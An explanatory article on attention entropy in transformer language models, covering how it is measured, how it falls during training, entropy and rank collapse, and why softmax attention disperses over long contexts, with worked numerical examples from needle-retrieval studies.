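# Attention entropy and how transformers locate distant tokens

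## What does attention entropy measure, and what has it to do with finding a distant token?

Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head spreads its attention over a text. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, that move information from one position in the text to another. Transformers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict each token from the ones before it. If a question depends on a contract clause forty pages back, attention heads have to move information from the clause's few tokens to the position where the answer begins. One proposed explanation of how they do this over long distances is that their attention starts out spread thinly over the whole text and training concentrates it on a few tokens, which lowers its entropy.

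### How a head weights earlier tokens

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result to it, so in later layers the vector at one position can also hold information about other tokens.

Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices and gets three smaller vectors: a query, a key and a value. It takes the query of the current token and forms its dot product with the key of every token it can see. Divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension, this product is the attention logit s_j of token j. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, which yields attention weights a_j that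 are positive and sum to 1. For one query, the head's output is

output = W_O Σ_j a_j W_V x_j, with a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Here x_j is the residual stream at token j, the matrix W_V produces the values, and W_O maps the weighted sum back into the residual stream. The sums run over the query's own position and the positions before it. A causal mask sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the model cannot use the tokens it has to predict. Some layers have a narrower mask. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models in which three of every four layers cover only a window of 512 tokens, so a fact 30,000 tokens back can reach the answer in one step only through the remaining quarter of the layers.

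Elhage and colleagues stress that the formula combines two separable operations. The weights a_j determine which tokens the head draws on, and entropy depends only on these weights. W_V and W_O determine what the head takes from those tokens and in what form it passes this on.

### The entropy of the weights

For one query of one head, attention entropy is

H = −Σ_j a_j ln a_j

With the natural logarithm, entropy H is measured in nats. It is 0 when a single token holds all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when each of n visible tokens holds 1/n. Because this maximum rises with the length of the text, raw values from short and long texts are hard to compare, so some researchers divide by it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, use H/ln n, which runs from 0 to 1 at any length. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*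 (2026), a study of image models, does the same. It measures the distance of attention separately, because a head can attend to its near neighbours and still spread its weight thinly among them. A head with low entropy may be attending to an adjacent token or to one 100,000 positions away.

A third form is exp(H), the effective number of attended tokens. If five tokens have equal weight, exp(H) is 5. For an uneven distribution, exp(H) is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. Ecologists calculate the effective number of species in a habitat in much the same way.

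Take a text of 1,000 tokens in which one token, the needle, holds the answer.

| Attention weights over 1,000 tokens | H (nats) | H/ln n | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every token | 6.91 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 on the needle, the rest spread evenly | 1.02 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 on an irrelevant first token, the rest spread evenly | 1.02 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 0.09 on each of ten needle tokens, the rest spread evenly | 3.09 | 0.45 | 21.9 |

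The second and third rows have the same entropy because the formula adds up the same terms in a different order. Rearranging the weights among the tokens doesn't change H, so entropy carries no information about which token the head found. Tokui and colleagues give the same warning about their own measurements.

In the last row, the needle is ten tokens long. It still has 0.9 of the weight in total, but the entropy is three times as high as in the second row. Entropy also depends on how the remaining weight is spread. In the second row, about nine tenths of the 1.02 nats come from the tenth of the weight that falls outside the needle. If that tenth were all on one other token, H would be 0.33 with the needle's share unchanged. This may be why *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which applies attention entropy to reinforcement learning for reasoning, also tries a variant that keeps only the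 k largest weights and rescales them to sum to 1.

Dividing entropy by ln n does not make texts of different lengths fully comparable. If the text grows to 100,000 tokens and the needle still receives 0.9 of the attention, raw entropy rises from 1.02 to 1.48 nats, while the normalised value falls from 0.147 to 0.128. Attention therefore appears more diffuse by the raw measure and sharper by the normalised one, even though the needle's share has not changed.

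In practice, attention heads often focus sharply on irrelevant tokens. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, Chen and colleagues identified heads whose entropy was consistently low or consistently high across eleven tasks. The low-entropy heads mostly attended to nearby tokens or to attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive a large share of attention regardless of relevance. The high-entropy heads attended to selected tokens scattered across the text, and disabling these heads reduced performance the most. These results come from only one small model, but they are enough to show that low entropy can't be read as a sign of success.

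Entropy becomes informative about relevance once someone marks the relevant tokens. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how models count items in long texts, computes entropy over only the target's occurrences and separately measures the total weight on them. Its score multiplies the two. A head that covers all N occurrences evenly gets full credit for its total weight, while a head that puts the same total on one occurrence gets 1/N of that.

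### What an average hides

A large model has hundreds of heads or more, and each head produces a new set of weights for every query. Published entropy figures are therefore nearly always averages, and the choice of average matters.

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, average attention entropy over all query positions, heads and examples. This global mean works well as a warning sign for unstable training, which is what they wanted, but it is too coarse for studying retrieval because predicting most tokens doesn't require a distant fact. Chen and colleagues use only the last token's query. Tokui and colleagues use the queries that predict the first three tokens of the answer, which is closer to the moment of retrieval, but they still average over 300 examples and all the heads in six layers. For the version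 of their smaller model with 16 heads per layer, the result is the mean of 86,400 entropies.

Such an average can hide a few sharp heads. Tokui and colleagues find that the same version, after training on long texts, has on average seven retrieval heads (heads that attend to the needle as the model copies it) out of 96. If the entropy of those seven fell from 5 nats to 1 while the other 89 stayed the same, the mean would fall by 0.29 nats, which a slight drift in the other heads could cancel.

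*From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots each head's entropy against the query and finds that some heads stay below about 0.00001 for every query, while others vary with the query. The rigid heads lower the average entropy regardless of the query.

A layer's entropy also depends on when its heads are averaged. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the attention weights of all heads in a layer before taking the entropy, which can make the layer look diffuse even when each head focuses on a single token. For example, if ten heads each put all their weight on a different token, every head has an entropy of 0, but the averaged weights have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

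### Needle tests and RULER

Researchers can test whether a model finds distant tokens by hiding a short fact in a long, irrelevant text and asking the model for it. Gregory Kamradt introduced this method, called the needle test, in 2023, using essays by Paul Graham as the irrelevant text. Because the tester chooses where to put the fact, they know exactly which tokens are relevant, which is rarely true of ordinary documents.

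The plain version soon became too easy. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) report that the models they tested found single needles almost perfectly but lost a lot of accuracy on slightly harder tasks as the text grew. RULER is a suite of thirteen tasks, which they ran at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples for each task at each length. Eight are needle tests. A typical needle assigns a "magic number" to a word, and the question at the end asks for that word's number. The harder variants add needles with other words as distractors, give one word several numbers and ask for all of them, or ask about several words at once. In the most difficult setting, the haystack consists entirely of distractor needles. There Yi-34B, the model Hsieh and colleagues examined most closely, lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens and often returned a number from near the right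 needle.

The other five tasks require more than looking up a planted fact. In one, the model must follow a chain of variable assignments (X2 = X1, X3 = X2) scattered through the text. In two others, it must find the most common words in a long list. The last two are question-answering tasks with irrelevant paragraphs added. A program scores each answer by checking whether it contains the expected words or numbers. A model's "effective length" is the longest text at which its average score stays above 85.6%, the score of Llama 2 7B at 4,000 tokens. For most of the 2024 models, this was well short of the advertised length.

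Not all RULER tasks require sharp attention. A single needle is in one place, so a head that retrieves it should put nearly all its weight there. The most common words in a list are spread throughout it, so finding them might require a head with high entropy. An overall RULER score combines both kinds of task, so comparing it with an entropy figure requires knowing which tasks were included.

Hsieh and colleagues list further limits of RULER. It gives one score per length, regardless of how deep in the text the needle lies, and they could not verify that its artificial tasks stand in for real ones. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) have since provided some reassurance on the second point. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, they trained 26 comparable models whose RULER scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 44.7 to 67.7. Those scores correlated closely with two other measures of long-context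 ability, one of which includes question answering and document reranking.

### Three claims in the sharpening account

The statement that models find distant tokens by sharpening their attention bundles together three claims:

1. Attention becomes concentrated, at least in some heads.
2. The weight falls on the relevant token.
3. This concentration is what produces the right answer.

Entropy measures how concentrated attention is, and computing it requires no knowledge of the task. Researchers can also force attention to concentrate by lowering the temperature, a constant that divides all the logits. When Zhai and colleagues cut the temperature of an image model from 1 to 0.1 early in training, entropy fell to near zero. But dividing by a positive constant leaves the tokens in the same order, so the extra weight goes to whichever tokens already had the highest logits, whether or not the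 needle is among them.

Finding out whether attention falls on the relevant token requires measuring that token's share of the weight. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured this share in 126,473 trials on five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for the code. Liu took the eight heads that attended most to the statement in a short text and recorded the share of their weight it still received when surrounded by other material. The logarithm of that share explained 35 to 58% of the variance in how much probability the model lost on the right answer, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2 to 8%.

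Most of the loss came from rival statements that gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the loss with at least one rival present was roughly 9 to 110 times the loss without any. Entropy can fail to reflect this effect, because a head can move its weight from the true code to a false one while its entropy stays the same. In texts without rivals, where losses were small, the share of attention explained only 2 to 10% of the variance.

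Liu rightly calls this evidence predictive rather than causal, because the attention and the loss came from the same run of the model and nobody altered the attention to see whether the answer would change. Concentration on the needle could accompany right answers without producing them in at least two ways. A head may put 0.9 of its attention on the needle but pass on nothing useful, because W_V and W_O pick out the wrong part of the residual stream there, while a different head supplies the answer. Or earlier layers may have written a clearer representation of the needle into its residual stream, which would raise its logit and also make its content easier to use. The sharper attention would then be one effect of the improvement, perhaps a minor one. Separating these possibilities takes an experiment that changes a head's attention weights, keeps the values fixed, and checks whether the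 answer changes.

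## How does attention entropy change during training, and why does it fall?

Before training, a transformer's query and key matrices usually hold small random numbers. All tokens then get similar logits and nearly equal attention, so entropy starts close to its maximum, ln n. Almost any preference a head learns will lower it, so a fall is weak evidence that the head has learned something useful. The timing and size of the fall matter more, as does which tokens gain weight.

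### Entropy collapse

Entropy falls most steeply when training fails. Zhai and colleagues tracked entropy in models for images, speech and text, and found that sharp dips coincided with swings in the loss. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned image model, entropy dropped to nearly zero, which they named entropy collapse, and training diverged.

Their tenfold cut in temperature gives some evidence about whether falling entropy causes instability. When they made the cut at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still warming up, the curvature of the loss rose above the level at which training steps diverge, and training became unstable. The same cut at epoch 50 lowered entropy less. The curvature stayed below the threshold and the model recovered, though it ended up less accurate than a model trained without the cut. Training can therefore survive some falls in entropy. The experiment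 also doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because dividing the logits by 0.1 makes them ten times as sensitive to every change in the query and key weights.

Zhai and colleagues also proved how low entropy can go for weights of a given size. Let W_Q and W_K be the matrices that produce queries and keys, and X the matrix of token vectors. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Define σ as the spectral norm of W_K W_Qᵀ times that of XXᵀ. For n tokens, and logits without the usual division by the square root of the dimension,

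H ≥ ln(1 + (n−1)e^(−Δ)) + (n−1)Δe^(−Δ) / (1 + (n−1)e^(−Δ)), with Δ = σ√(n/(n−1))

The right-hand side is the entropy when one token's logit exceeds all the others by Δ and the others are equal. For 1,000 tokens, where the maximum entropy is 6.91 nats, this lower bound is 6.40 nats at σ = 5, 0.48 at σ = 10 and 0.00004 at σ = 20. Doubling the norm can therefore take a head from almost uniform attention to focusing on a single token. Because the formula gives only a lower bound, small weights rule out very low entropy, but large weights allow it without guaranteeing it.

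The proposed remedy, σReparam, controls how fast the spectral norm of each weight matrix can grow. It replaces each matrix W with γW/‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and γ is a single learned number that starts at 1. Under common optimisers such as Adam, the spectral norm of an update tends to grow with the width of the matrix, so the norms of large matrices can grow very quickly. With σReparam, the norm changes only through γ, at a rate that doesn't depend on the matrix's size.

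The standard image model diverged under seven of eight tested combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. With σReparam it converged under all eight, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. A version that fixed the norm and left out γ reached only 69.8%, against 82.2% for σReparam, though under a somewhat different training recipe. This suggests that the model benefits from being able to enlarge its weights, and so sharpen attention, as long as it does so gradually. Zhai and colleagues applied the method to every linear layer, so the gain in stability could also come from parts of the network unrelated to attention.

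### Rank collapse, the opposite failure

Very high entropy is dangerous, as is very low entropy. When every token attends equally to every other, each receives the same average, and the tokens' vectors become alike. Researchers call this rank collapse because the matrix of outputs approaches rank one. It makes the gradients that train the queries and keys vanish.

In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) derive both failures from one theory of transformers at initialisation. Because the weights are random, the logits are approximately draws from a normal distribution. They write its standard deviation as b√(ln n), where b sets the scale of the initial query and key weights. They then use results from the random energy model in statistical physics, in which each state of a system has a random energy and a probability given by the same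 formula as softmax.

For infinitely long sequences, attention changes abruptly at a critical scale b_c = √(2/(q(q−p))), where q is the average squared length of the token vectors divided by their dimension, and p is the average overlap between different tokens. Below b_c, attention is nearly uniform, and a layer without other safeguards makes all tokens alike. Above b_c, the few tokens with the largest random logits keep a fixed share of the attention however long the text is.

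Giorlandino and Goldt measure concentration by the sum of squared attention weights, Σ_j a_j². As the sequence gets longer, this sum tends to 0 if the scale b is below its critical value b_c, and to 1 − b_c/b if b is above it. At twice the critical scale the limit is 0.5, the same as when two tokens split all the attention equally. For unrelated tokens with q = 1, b_c is √2, which for 1,000 tokens corresponds to a logit standard deviation of about 3.7. Real sequences are finite, so the change is more gradual than the formula implies.

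A deep model needs small initial query and key weights to avoid entropy collapse. It also needs strong residual connections, which add each token's vector back after attention, to avoid rank collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer models on short stories, using two initializations from each regime. The models that started in either collapse regime failed to learn. In a one-layer model, attention diversified during training when the initial weights were small, but entropy fell quickly towards zero when they were large.

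Above the threshold, random numbers determine which tokens attention concentrates on, regardless of their relevance. The theory describes a network before training, so it explains why healthy training starts from high entropy but not why entropy then falls.

### Falls that coincide with learning

To connect a fall in attention entropy with something the model has learned, researchers need a task whose correct attention pattern they know. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. The model reads 16 random bits and then has to produce 16 more, each of which is the parity (odd or even) of three of the input bits. The three positions differ for each output bit but stay the same throughout training.

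A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this in sudden steps. The loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped as the model learned a single output bit. During one such drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, the entropy of two heads fell sharply as their attention shifted from roughly uniform towards the three correct positions for that bit. Baherwani and colleagues average the attention weights over a batch before calculating entropy, which does little harm here because the correct pattern is the same for every input.

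Finding the parity of three particular bits out of 16 calls for concentrated attention. Under uniform attention, a head in a one-layer model would pass on little more than the number of ones among the 16 bits, which doesn't determine the parity of any three bits. Attention split equally among three positions has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, compared with 2.77 nats for uniform attention over all 16.

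Baherwani and colleagues then supplied the pattern themselves, on a harder version of the task where each output depends on eight bits. In every head, they added a constant to the logits of the correct tokens. The model converged in under 1,000 steps, whereas without this bias it had made almost no progress after 10,000, so the rest of the calculation was easy to learn once attention was on the correct tokens.

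The number of possible patterns may explain the difficulty better than the need to sharpen attention. There are 16 ways to choose one bit from 16, 560 ways to choose three, 12,870 ways to choose eight and one way to choose all of them. Patterns with one relevant bit, or with all of them, were the easiest to learn, although the former need the largest fall in entropy and the latter need none. Attention spread evenly over eight of 16 bits has an entropy of 2.08 nats, so the harder, eight-bit version requires a smaller fall than the easier one. An equally strong bias towards the wrong tokens would also have lowered entropy, but the added bias directed attention to the right ones.

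Distance also made the search harder. In a second task, each sequence consists of 16 rows of coloured cells, and each cell's colour depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows put those cells further back in the sequence. Models took longer to start making progress as the rows grew, and with 512 cells per row, none made progress in 10,000 steps. With a bias towards the correct cells, models started making progress after only about 100 steps at any row length.

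Both tasks are artificial, so Baherwani and colleagues also examined Pythia, a family of small language models with copies saved throughout training. In models of 14 to 410 million parameters, they found when each began to complete a given text correctly, for example by predicting the last item of a repeated string. They then ran the last copy saved before that point, but replaced the attention weights of selected heads with those the next copy computed on the same text, keeping the older copy's values. Replacing the attention weights of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement.

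Because only the weights changed, this is direct evidence that learned attention patterns can produce right answers. The evidence is limited, however, because Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads for the size of their effect, removed heads whose attention to the first token rose for every query, and worked mostly with single texts. The replacement also changed both where the heads attended and how sharply. In a sentence about Mary and John, one head put a lot of its weight on "John" before the replacement and most of it on "Mary", the correct answer, afterwards.

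Baherwani and colleagues caution that their artificial tasks involve finding fixed positions. Attention patterns that depend on content may behave differently, such as those of induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token. Finding a needle in a long text also depends on content, so the same caution may apply there.

### Anchor and explorer tokens in reinforcement learning

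Attention entropy need not keep falling in later stages of training. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model writes several answers to each maths problem, and training makes the tokens of well-rewarded answers more likely. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* tracks entropy during this training in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In the paper, anchor tokens are the 20% of tokens in each answer with the lowest normalised entropy at one middle layer, and explorer tokens are the 20% with the highest.

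The average entropy of both groups drifted during training, but the gap between them persisted. Anchors rank below explorers by definition, since the tokens are sorted again for each new batch of answers. The gap's persistence is still informative, because training could have made attention equally concentrated for all tokens.

Training only on anchors, the most sharply focused tokens, was stable but averaged 31.7% on four sets of maths problems, compared with 34.4% for training on all tokens. Training only on explorers broke down in five of eight runs. The other three runs scored 12.3% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 5.8% for training on all tokens. Because this score excludes the failed runs, it suggests only that explorers contain something useful for training.

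Keeping all tokens and shifting the emphasis from low to high entropy during training raised the average to 37.2%. The reverse order gave 36.9%, so the average seems to have depended more on changing the emphasis over time than on the direction of the change. The order made a larger difference on AIME, where low to high gave 9.8% and the reverse gave 3.8%.

Some findings about the two groups depend on how entropy is defined. The study compares normalised entropy, raw entropy, raw entropy for only the first 512 tokens of each answer, and raw entropy over the 256 largest weights. Under all four definitions, however, anchors concentrate a given share of their attention on fewer tokens than explorers do.

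Anchors attend slightly further back than explorers when tokens are ranked by normalised entropy, but explorers attend much further back when the ranking uses raw entropy. Raw entropy can be higher for later tokens, so ranking by it tends to select them as explorers, and later tokens have more distant text to attend to. The difference shrinks in the first 512 tokens and is weak for the 256 largest weights. A claim that high-entropy tokens draw on distant context could therefore come entirely from the choice of formula.

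### Can attention sharpen when the task doesn't require it?

In the parity task, entropy fell because the model needed particular tokens. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, show that it can also fall without any such need. They reduce a head to a value vector v_j and a logit s_j for each of n tokens, and let training adjust all of these freely. (They use the letter a for logits and s for weights, the reverse of the notation here.) The head's output is o = Σ_j a_j v_j, and its task is to point in the direction of a fixed vector w. The loss is

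L = ln(1 + exp(−w·o))

This loss depends only on the head's output. The head can produce the same output by averaging many suitable values with equal weights or by putting all its weight on one suitable value. The loss is the same for both, so it does not favor concentrated attention.

Let u_j = w·v_j, which measures how far token j's value points in the desired direction. The weighted average m = Σ_j a_j u_j equals w·o, so the loss falls as m rises. The slope of the loss has size g = 1/(1 + e^m), which is always positive. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then gives

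du_j/dt = g‖w‖² a_j

ds_j/dt = g a_j (u_j − m)

The first equation implies that a token's value improves faster the more attention the token already has. The second implies that a token's logit rises if its value is better than the weighted average and falls if it is worse.

Both equations have plus signs because descent has to raise m to reduce the loss. Varre and colleagues print minus signs in their main statement of the equations, but with those signs the head's loss would increase. The derivation in their appendix has plus signs, and their proofs rely on them.

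Varre and colleagues compare the second equation to replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which types with above-average fitness increase their share of a population. Fitness corresponds to u_j. The comparison understates the effect because a token's u_j increases as its weight grows, while fitness is fixed in the simplest evolutionary models.

The proof assumes that all logits start at zero, so that attention is uniform, and that no two tokens start with the same u_j. Write Z for the sum of the exponentiated logits. For any two tokens i and j,

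d(u_i − u_j)/dt = (g‖w‖²/Z)(e^(s_i) − e^(s_j))

d(e^(−s_j) − e^(−s_i))/dt = (g/Z)(u_i − u_j)

Suppose token i starts with a better value than token j. Its logit then moves ahead of token j's, by the second equation, and this widens its lead in value, by the first. The product of the two gaps starts at zero and its rate of change is always positive, so neither gap can close again. The tokens keep their initial order throughout training, and the differences between their values only grow.

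To show that one token takes everything, call the initial leader token 0 and consider the ratio a_j/a_0 for any other token. With ‖w‖ = 1, Varre and colleagues prove that

a_j/a_0 ≤ 1/(1 + (δ/n)G(t)), where G(t) = ∫₀ᵗ g dt′

and δ is the smallest initial difference between any two u_j. The slope g shrinks as the loss shrinks, but so slowly that its running total G grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of t. Every ratio therefore goes to zero. Attention ends up on a single token and entropy tends to zero, even though solutions with spread-out attention exist.

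### A worked case with two tokens

Take two tokens with u_0 = 1 and u_1 = −1, equal initial weights and ‖w‖ = 1. The equations then have an exact solution:

t = e^m + m − 1, a_0 = ½(1 + m/√(m² + 4))

| m | Time t | Loss | Weight on token 0 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.313 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.127 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 152 | 0.0067 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
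| 10 | 22,035 | 0.00005 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

If we freeze both weights at one half and train only the values, m grows at half the speed for any given loss, so the head reaches every row of the table in exactly twice the time. It reaches a loss of 0.0067 at t = 305 instead of 152, with its entropy still at the maximum. By then both values point in the desired direction, with u_0 = 6 and u_1 = 4. When the weights can change too, u_0 reaches 5.2 while u_1 gets stuck at −0.2, because token 1 receives too little attention to improve.

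So concentration speeds up learning here but isn't necessary for it. Attention also keeps concentrating long after the loss has nearly stopped improving. Between the last two rows, entropy falls by two thirds while the loss falls by less than 0.007.

### When the effect weakens, and what the model leaves out

The result depends on the loss. If the head is trained with squared error to match a target vector exactly, the error shrinks exponentially fast. The total G then stays finite, so attention sharpens somewhat and stops. Varre and colleagues found more sharpening in versions of this problem that take longer to solve. The effect is also weaker than in classification when the target is a probability distribution instead of a single right answer. Language models are trained on a mixture of such cases. A copied code has only one correct next token, while most ordinary sentences could continue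 in several ways, so the strength of the effect may vary with the text.

The concentration of attention on one token also depends on softmax. When a sigmoid sets each token's weight separately, the comparison with the average disappears from the equations, and in the simulations attention did not concentrate on one token. Freezing the values would also remove the feedback between value and weight, so Varre and colleagues attribute the effect to training the two together.

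One test of the idea used a small transformer that sorts sequences of ten tokens into four classes. Each token on its own reveals the class, so the model can classify a sequence correctly however it distributes its attention. A model with one softmax head nevertheless concentrated its attention on a few tokens. Swapping its most attended token for one from another class often changed its prediction, although the other nine still indicated the original class. The problem lessened with more heads and layers, because different heads attended to different tokens.

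In two 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their attention function, the softmax model put a larger share of its attention on the top token than the sigmoid model did. This result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the same feedback caused the difference, because softmax also makes tokens compete for a fixed total of attention at every step.

The simplified head's logits are free numbers, whereas a real head computes them from queries and keys that all positions share, so the matrix W_K W_Qᵀ doesn't appear in the simplified head. Varre and colleagues cite work by Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024) that ties localised attention to the eigenvalues of this matrix, a possible cause of low entropy that the simplified head can't represent. The proofs also assume that the gradient always points along w, and they leave out the finite steps, random batches and adaptive step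 sizes of real training. In some experiments, attention sharpened even though the gradient did not stay aligned with w.

The most important difference from the parity task is why attention concentrates on a particular token. In the simplified head, all tokens could have served equally well, and attention concentrates on whichever had the best value at random initialisation. In the parity task, only three positions hold the information, so a head that settled on others would be useless however low its entropy. Retrieving a needle is closer to the parity task, because uniform attention over thousands of tokens would dilute the needle's value almost to nothing. But the feedback between values and weights could still sharpen attention more than retrieval requires, and it could produce equally low entropy in heads that never attend to the needle.

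## How sharp must attention be in a long context, and does sharpening it help?

A head that concentrates on one token in a short text can lose that concentration in a long one, even though its learned matrices stay the same. Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so each added token takes some attention away from all the others. If the logits stay within fixed limits, any single token's share of attention, including the needle's, shrinks towards zero as the text grows, an effect researchers call dispersion.

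### Why attention disperses

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose a head sees n tokens whose logits all lie between m and M. Call δ = M − m the logit spread, and let θ be the temperature, which is normally 1. The weight of token k is

a_k = exp(s_k/θ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/θ)

The numerator is at most exp(M/θ). Each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/θ), so the denominator is at least n·exp(m/θ). Dividing one by the other gives

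a_k ≤ exp(δ/θ)/n

For a fixed spread and temperature, doubling the length of the text halves this upper bound. The bound also keeps entropy within δ/θ nats of its maximum, ln n, because every −ln a_k is at least ln n − δ/θ and entropy is the weighted average of these terms. Normalised entropy therefore tends to 1 as n grows.

To extend the result to a whole transformer, we have to show that the logits stay bounded as the text gets longer. Veličković and colleagues assume a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite set. Feedforward layers are continuous, so they map closed and bounded sets to closed and bounded sets. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it stays within their convex hull. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the queries, keys and logits have bounds that don't depend on n. For any positive ε, there is then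 a length beyond which every weight in every head is below ε.

The theorem applies to heads that use softmax over the whole text at a temperature above zero. It doesn't apply to heads with a fixed window, because the window limits how many tokens they attend to. It also doesn't apply to heads with an ALiBi position bias, which subtracts a penalty proportional to distance and so lets logits fall without limit.

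The theorem also applies only to a model with fixed parameters. Further training on longer texts could widen the spread δ, but Veličković and colleagues show that δ is at most twice the product of the spectral norms of W_Q and W_K and the lengths of the largest vectors those matrices act on. Keeping attention sharp in longer texts may therefore require larger query and key weights, and Zhai and colleagues showed that larger weights also make entropy collapse possible.

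### Finding the largest item in a set

To observe dispersion, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head. Each item in a set has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes, and the network must name the class of the item with the highest priority. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 81.3% on 256, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. The head focused on the top item in small sets, but its attention became closer to uniform in large ones.

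The drop also occurs because networks can't always tell the highest priorities apart. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) treats this as a failure of resolution, separate from dispersion. With n random priorities between 0 and 1, the average gap between the highest two is 1/(n+1), or about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. Mohsenvand's softmax networks, trained on the same task, misjudged priorities by a few thousandths of the range. Errors of that size rarely matter among 16 items, but among thousands they can give the wrong item the highest logit.

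Veličković and colleagues also asked Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, for the maximum of increasingly long sequences. The entropy of its first-layer attention heads rose with sequence length. This is weaker evidence than the set experiment, because raw entropy can rise with length even when the relevant token keeps its share of attention. First-layer heads also work from token vectors that don't yet contain information about the surrounding text, so they probably don't pick out the largest number.

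### How large a lead does a token need?

Suppose the needle is one token, and its logit exceeds those of n − 1 equal rivals by Δ. At temperature 1 its weight is

a = 1 / (1 + (n−1)e^(−Δ))

Setting a = 0.9 gives Δ = ln(9(n−1)). The required lead grows slowly, by 0.69 for every doubling of the text.

To see how large a lead is possible in practice, Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and measured the logit spread of every head. The spreads ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 and averaged 5.69. The last two columns below give the highest weight one token could reach with the average spread and with the widest.

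| Tokens | Lead needed for 90% of the weight | Highest weight, spread 5.69 | Highest weight, spread 14.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 23% | 99.96% |
| 4,000 | 10.5 | 7% | 99.8% |
| 128,000 | 14.0 | 0.23% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.03% | 72% |

These are upper bounds, because they are calculated with one token's logit at the top of the range and all the others at the bottom. Only the row for 4,000 tokens matches the length of the measured text. The other rows use the same spreads, though a longer text may well contain tokens with more extreme logits.

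An average head in Gemma 2B could not put even a tenth of its attention on one token out of 4,000. But retrieval doesn't have to depend on average heads. Tokui and colleagues found about seven retrieval heads among 96, and a few heads with widely spread logits could find the relevant token while the rest disperse their attention. These heads need a wide spread, but it isn't enough, since the token with the highest logit may be irrelevant.

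The same numbers show why the theorem doesn't predict when a given model will fail. With a spread of 14.78, a head could keep 90% of its attention on one token in a context of up to about 290,000 tokens. The widest head in the larger Gemma 7B had a spread of 32.74, which would be enough for about 18 trillion. The theorem also doesn't determine how small a weight must be before the answer changes. Veličković and colleagues' proof that dispersion causes errors relies on the weight becoming too small for the computer's number format to register. A real model could fail long before the weight gets that small, or it could still answer correctly with a small weight if the values of the other tokens largely cancel out.

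### Close rivals and long needles

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured logit leads directly in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They hid a passage containing the answer among repeated filler sentences and "hard distractors", passages on the same topic that don't contain the answer. The answer passage's average logit was about 7 to 10 above the filler's, but only 2 to 3 above the hard distractors'.

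In a text of 128,000 tokens, a single token needs a lead of 14.0 to get 90% of the attention weight, which is above the measured range of 7 to 10. A passage needs a smaller lead because its tokens' weights add up. If k needle tokens share the same logit, they need a lead of ln(9(n−k)/k) to get 90% of the weight between them. For a passage of 125 tokens in the same text, that is 9.1, which is within the measured range. The formula from Gao and colleagues leaves out the passage's length, so it understates the passage's share of the weight.

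Hard distractors are a much greater obstacle. The average difference between the two leads was 5.83, so each hard-distractor token adds about e^5.83, or 340, times as much to the softmax denominator as a filler token. If a tenth of the distracting text is hard, that tenth accounts for 97% of what the distracting text adds to the denominator. Accuracy followed a similar pattern in one test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 128,000 tokens, where making the first tenth of the distractors hard caused 58% of the loss that came from making all of them hard. How sharp attention must be therefore depends heavily on how many close rivals the needle has, which agrees with Liu's result for rival codes.

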